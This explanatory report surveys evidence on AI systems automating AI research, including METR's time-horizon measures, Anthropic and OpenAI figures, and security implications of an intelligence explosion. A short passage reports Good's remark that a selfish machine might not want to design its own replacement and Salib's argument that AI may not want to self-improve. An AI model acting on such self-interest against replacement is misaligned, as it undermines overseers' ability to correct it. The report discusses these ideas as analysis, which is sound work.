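# Whether AI Can Speed Up Its Own Development, and What That Would Mean for Security and Counter-Terrorism

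## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that goes into making new AI systems, including developing ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, and training and testing models. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a large part of it. This has revived interest in an old idea called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but now seems plausible because the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems are skilled at programming, mathematics and research. Companies are starting to pursue it. Conitzer also argued that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn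 out.

Faster AI research matters for security largely because of timing. Armies, intelligence services and police forces plan over years. If AI shortens the gap between one generation of AI systems and the next, these organisations have less time to prepare for what the next generation lets an enemy do, and a state that develops it first might extend its lead. How likely this is depends on how AI research works and what limits its pace.

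### How a new AI system comes about

AI research starts with an idea, such as a change to the model's structure or a new source of training data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research that follows into designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, which suggest new ideas. Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large one has to run across many machines at once, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first and extrapolate, though what works at small scale may fail at large scale.

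The ideas that survive go into a large training run, called pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge number of examples, many of them from the internet. This stage needs a lot of computing power and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while data preparation and some of the later training still require a lot of human labour. A single run can last three months or more.

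Further training then shapes the raw model. In one method that has mattered a lot lately, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the kind of text that led to correct answers. Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits this method with many of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics. Finally, the developer tests the model for ability and danger, releases it or holds it back, and keeps monitoring and updating it. In practice, these stages overlap.

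AI development depends on research labour, data and compute, which is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. Labour and compute can partly substitute for each other. The concept of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, explains how. If a developer finds a training method that reaches the same ability with half the computation, its effective compute doubles without any new chips. A company that wants a stronger model can therefore buy hardware or pay people to find better methods, and AI systems might also be able to do the work of finding those methods.

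AI R&D automation is the share of this work that AI systems do instead of people. It can range from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every stage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that the tasks may also change as automation increases, with people moving from running experiments to checking that AI systems have designed and run them correctly.

### Good's argument and its hidden step

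In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would make all later machines.

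Unlike a better aeroplane, a better AI system might help design its successor, because designing machines is itself something a machine can do, and can do better than its predecessor did. Good had sketched this idea three years earlier. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

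The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that a lack of thinking is what limits progress. Good's passage does not mention experiments, shortages of data or chip factories. In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have an upper limit, and thought it unlikely. An editor's note printed with the essay cautioned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them.

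In Good's account, the process begins after a machine has surpassed people at everything. Today's systems are strong at some research tasks and weak at others, so a feedback loop could start earlier than Good imagined, while people are still part of it and slowing it down.

### Help, acceleration and a loop that sustains itself

Public discussion tends to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

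In the most modest sense, AI speeds up AI research by helping researchers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. This clearly helps, but it does not show how much faster the research goes, since the researchers may have been waiting for chips or good ideas rather than code.

A stronger claim is that AI progress has accelerated. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate for Anthropic. According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by the blogger invertedpassion (2026), METR found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the change to Anthropic's own use of AI. Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people, so a measured acceleration is weak evidence of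 AI's contribution until someone has separated the causes.

A still stronger claim is that the acceleration will sustain itself. As a made-up example, suppose each new generation of AI improves on the last by the same amount and takes twelve months to build. If AI help cuts this to six months for every later generation, progress doubles in speed and stays there. If instead each generation halves the time needed for the next, they take twelve months, then six, then three, then one and a half, and the total never exceeds twenty-four months, however many generations follow. No real process could go on like that for long, but the arithmetic explains the word "explosion". In current usage, an intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

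Which of the two patterns holds depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than improvements become harder to find. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who come from universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

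### Loops through software and loops through chips

AI can feed back into its own development in several ways, which differ mainly in generation time, the time one feedback cycle takes.

In the software feedback loop, AI improves algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. For example, an AI system finds a more efficient training method, and the developer uses it to train a successor or improve the existing model, then puts the result to work on research almost immediately. The new system is more capable, and if it also needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies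 employ.

AI can also speed up AI research through chips, either by helping to design better ones or by helping to produce more of them, with better manufacturing methods and eventually robots. Both routes take years, because new designs have to be manufactured and installed in data centres, and more production requires more factories. The software loop could repeat several times before a new chip plant is finished, which is why most of the recent argument concerns software.

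AI research still takes time when AI speeds it up. If training the next system takes three months, that system isn't ready until the three months are over, and each experiment uses chips that could have run more AI researchers.

One objection is that better chips have powered better chip-design tools for decades without compressing years of progress into months. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept the precedent but reply that as AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process. The reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the tasks that remain with people.

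### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit that works on security and new technology, has tried to make the term "recursive self-improvement" usable for governments. In August 2026, it began a programme on the subject with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines it as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code so that it becomes meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements.

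The second half of that definition separates recursive self-improvement from routine AI-assisted development. A company whose engineers write code faster with an AI assistant is doing routine development. The process becomes recursive when their work produces a better assistant, which makes the next improvement come sooner. The IST expects recursive self-improvement to arrive through many compounding steps rather than a single breakthrough, and it acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely or pause. Because the process comes in degrees, any line between it and routine development will be partly a matter of choice. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written by Krystal Jackson for the institute, examines how to distinguish the two and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

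Researchers classify self-improvement in different ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification with no gain in ability, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code. Weak self-improvement means getting better within a fixed framework, with shrinking gains. Strong self-improvement means getting better at improving, which no deployed system has convincingly done, according to the paper. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and draws its main distinction between systems that improve against a fixed outside test and systems that can also change the test. Nearly all the papers study the fixed-test kind, usually with people auditing the results.

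People also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires humans to be out of the process altogether. Herb Scribner, in *What "RSI" means* (2026), an explainer for the news site Axios, defines the term as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and concludes that it "isn't here yet". Invertedpassion thinks a crude form is already happening. The two may agree on most of the facts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines RSI as a process in which improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and people can remain involved. It uses a separate term, autonomous recursive self-improvement, for cases where AI does most of the work with little human direction. A similar distinction avoids much confusion. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones, and full recursive self-improvement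 means that people are no longer needed for it.

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in "self-improvement" is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, meaning only that the process refers back to itself. No single program has to rewrite its own code, because the system that improves can be a company's models, staff, automated tests and data centres taken together.

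Settling the wording does not resolve Salvaggio's main worry. An automated loop needs a signal of what counts as better that can replace human judgement. A program can provide that signal in code and mathematics by checking the answer, but not for the choice of a research question. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled questions from unpublished conference papers and the researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they did not start over when an approach had clearly failed. This is good evidence against full automation with the systems in that study, but weaker evidence against a loop in which people still pick the questions. It also does not show how long the weakness will last.

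Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. In "AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve," a paper for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Peter Salib makes a related argument that if AI systems understand the risks of self-improvement before they can carry it out, the danger is somewhat lower than the standard account suggests. This applies only to systems that want to avoid those risks and can act on that wish, and it would not stop a company from ordering the work done.

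### What faster AI progress could change in security

Security capabilities are what states can do to defend themselves, attack, gather intelligence and stop terrorism, and what rival states, criminals and terrorist groups can do against them. Faster AI progress could increase all of these at once, so the net effect depends on who gains more and who gains first. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might threaten or take pre-emptive action.

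The offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking cheaper or easier than defending, also differs by field. In cyber security, attack and defence are both largely digital and might speed up together. Biology looks worse for the defender. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. Some tools serve both sides equally. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think the key question for such tools is whether defenders can put them to use before harmful uses spread.

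## Which parts of AI research AI systems now do

AI systems contribute most to the stages of research where a computer can check the result, and least to those where someone has to decide what is worth doing. They write nearly all the code at some companies, and they are very good at running experiments towards a goal set by a person. They can sometimes complete a whole project, but people still choose most of the research questions. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see their own work better than any outsider but have a commercial interest in their models looking capable. Most of the outside measurements come from METR.

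### Writing code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write, run and edit programs on its own. By May 2026, the share had passed 80 per cent. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that an Anthropic securities filing put the share above 90 per cent for that month. The May figure is probably too low, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically.

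Lines of code merged per engineer per day also grew. The number was level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. The securities filing reports more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that research sped up nearly as much.

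Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI also leads people to write code they would otherwise not have bothered with. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But the company would not otherwise have done the work, so the fixes were useful but did not save it four years of research.

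A more relevant measure is labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to match what they do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelve by November. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, compares an uplift of ten to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Overall progress speeds up by much less than the labour uplift, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas.

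However, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on real tasks in projects they knew well. METR allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks and forbade them on the rest. The tools slowed the developers down by 19 per cent, a figure also given in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

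The slowdown result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took about 4 per cent less time. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. This problem will get worse as the tools improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another approach.

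Code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's repair. Within two years, models went from solving a few per cent of these problems to solving nearly all that are solvable. But in March 2026, METR reported that people who maintain such projects had rejected about half of the passing repairs it showed them, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026). The repairs came from models of 2024 and 2025.

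The gap has probably narrowed since. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in, but human review has still become a bottleneck. Anthropic found that the Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website.

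### Running experiments towards a set goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which is a small version of what a researcher does once the goal is fixed. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

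The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already worked hard on the code for large training runs, so this result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other and with a skilled person is more useful, because they all start from the same code. In under a year, the models' best result went from slightly below what a skilled person can do in a working day to far above it.

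Models have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and could complete nearly all of the benchmark's tasks fifteen months later.

AI systems also do some of the everyday work around experiments. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several of the company's teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance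 fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

Performance varies widely by task, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish different kinds of job without human help. The estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The share of a company's code that a model writes therefore doesn't measure how much human direction the model needed. A model can write nearly all of the code and still fail at most of the hard programming jobs without help.

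Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. One possible reason for the contrast with Anthropic's crashing jobs is that it is clear when a crash has been fixed, whereas a flawed experiment can run without crashing and still produce a wrong result.

### Carrying out a whole project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents built on Claude took on an open problem in AI safety, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have a way to score it. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's score is the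 share of the gap that it closes:

share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. They closed 97 per cent of the gap, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week.

The agents ran for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people work about 80 hours in an ordinary week, so the agents had perhaps ten times as long. The extra time makes the result weaker evidence of how the agents' skill compares with people's, but it matters less for the pace of research, because a company can start more agents far more easily than it can hire more researchers, and can run them at the same time.

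Anthropic reports more serious limits. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents had a score to raise, much as in the test with the training code. Most research questions do not come with such a score.

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an early attempt at broader automation, a system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally accept more speculative and less finished work than the main conference. The study that Salvaggio cites found that agents can be much better at carrying out a project than at deciding when to abandon an approach.

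### Choosing what to try next

Researchers often speak of "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying and which results to trust. Anthropic tried to measure it using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before later correcting it. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

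This result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose these moments because the person had made a poor choice, so a model with equal judgement should also win more than half of them. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent. Taking 64 and 20 per cent at face value, a model would do better than a researcher overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence of improvement between models, because each was tested on the same moments, although the judge was also a Claude model.

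The strongest result in favour of AI judgement comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), which separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the person or model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

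Beating the best expert on each task is much harder than beating the average one. But there were only eight tasks, and in each the model worked on a question that someone else had already decided was worth asking.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing tests, where METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the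 bar".

These findings are consistent if models are now good at finding answers but still weak at judging which answers would be interesting. Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it might seem, because ideas that change the field arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal while people keep choosing the direction. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be an ability like any other, which models lack for a while and then acquire. The *TasteVal* trend supports this, though the training methods behind recent gains work best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, and noted that progress may not have sped up in the same way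 on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) after observing that AI agents often had the knowledge for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. Human completion time predicted fairly well whether a model would succeed.

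To measure it, METR collects tasks in software and research engineering and finds out how long each one takes people with the right expertise. It then has an AI system attempt them all and fits a curve to the results. The usual curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter. If k is 1, for example, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one.

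A system with a time horizon of twelve hours succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours. The time the system itself takes may differ. The figure covers only tasks like those in METR's collection, not everything a person can do in twelve hours.

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks, estimated a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the doubling time after the November update as about 3.6 months. It also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

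| Model | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | near the limit of the older tasks | Anthropic |
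| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | not given | Faisal |

This growth has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The latest models have reached about a working week, or 40 hours, which is roughly the top of her range, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

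However, the time horizon becomes harder to measure as models improve. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the best models could do nearly everything in the January collection of 228 tasks, leaving very few that could distinguish between strong models. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those, relying on estimates for the other 26. Timing people properly on week-long tasks means paying several experts for a week each per task, and some of them will fail the task.

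METR's November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, which can measure more capable systems but make success harder to judge. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks without checkable answers.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

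One reanalysis suggests that METR's doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

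The statistician William Fithian questions the assumption behind METR's curve that multiplying the human time by ten always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes turned out to be hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may reflect this easy range. The more recent gains are more impressive because they all lie beyond it.

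### How much of the whole job

Measurements of single steps don't show how much of AI research AI systems do overall, but Anthropic has tried to estimate that share for its own work. Based on ratings by its own models, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level. In March the figure was 1 per cent, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. The ratings are not neutral, because Anthropic's models were used to rate Anthropic's models, and they depend on what counts as leading a piece of work. But the estimate is useful because it suggests that the share of code Claude writes overstates its share of the research. People were still leading about three-quarters of the research by Anthropic's estimate, although Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code a month later.

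OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using $23,000 worth a day.

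These figures measure how much AI the company uses, and an agent can run all day and produce little of use. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the count began in January 2025, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot by then, so AI explains only part of the increase. The account shows more clearly where people are still involved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

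According to OpenAI's November figures, reported by EconoTimes, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks with no human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Those success rates look low beside METR's working week, and the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the time-horizon chart is badly misleading for this reason. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares results from real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's chart and on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data supported and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's own 80 per cent horizon was about twelve minutes.

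The comparison is indirect, because Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from other benchmarks. Employees may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, and Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may be ahead of both companies. The choice of an 80 per cent threshold also matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so their 50 per cent horizon on real work is probably around two hours, ten times their 80 per cent horizon. This means k is small in METR's curve. The success rate on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer, but agents are also unreliable on short tasks. Naam is right that a week-long time horizon does not mean a week of dependable work. If an agent gets one in five quarter-hour jobs wrong, a researcher still has to check every answer.

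## How much faster AI progress has become

AI researchers can get far more done without AI research moving much faster. The best estimate of the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI was probably the main cause. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, but the evidence about the cause is weaker, and Anthropic has kept most of that evidence private.

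### Why faster researchers need not mean faster progress

Suppose an experiment takes five days to program and five days to run. If an AI system does the programming ten times as fast, the experiment takes five and a half days instead of ten, and even instant programming could not bring it below five. The researcher can spend the spare days preparing other experiments, but those also need chips, and the company has a limited number.

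Extra experiments may also be less valuable than the first ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If researchers used to test their most promising ideas first, the extra ones AI lets them try are less promising on average, and ten times as many experiments will not produce ten times as many discoveries.

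Much of AI's progress has also come from buying more chips for training. Faster researchers find better algorithms sooner, but they don't make a company's stock of chips grow faster. So even if algorithms improved twice as fast as before, the overall pace of progress would less than double.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR carried out its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not try out the unreleased models itself. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned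 down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). To combine its benchmarks, the index uses item response theory, a method familiar from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

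where p is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the model gets half the tasks right. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, a model can have a score without taking every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the internal version at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Only sparse data link the internal tests to the public ones, so an AECI score and an ECI score are not directly comparable.

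To look for acceleration, METR fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. The speed-up is the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. A steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so if the slope doubles, time horizons double in about half the time.

Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, based on these scores and on evidence METR could not publish. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

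Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranged from 1.1, which would mean progress had hardly sped up, to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. The lower estimate suggests that a doubling at one company doesn't necessarily mean a doubling across the field.

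### A faster pace or a single jump

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier Claude models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single large jump followed by a return to the old pace, though the public models alone would allow that explanation. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9, whereas after a single jump they should have lowered it.

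There could have been both a jump and a faster pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line. This fit the data quite well, with a later slope about 1.6 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it, raised the ratio to about 1.7. The chart has few models and the uncertainty around each is large, so the data cannot establish the shape of the curve, but these versions suggest that a ratio of 1.9 may partly reflect a one-off gain rather than a lasting change of pace.

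Another blogger, nostalgebraist, questions in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) whether the change had much to do with AI doing research. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later.

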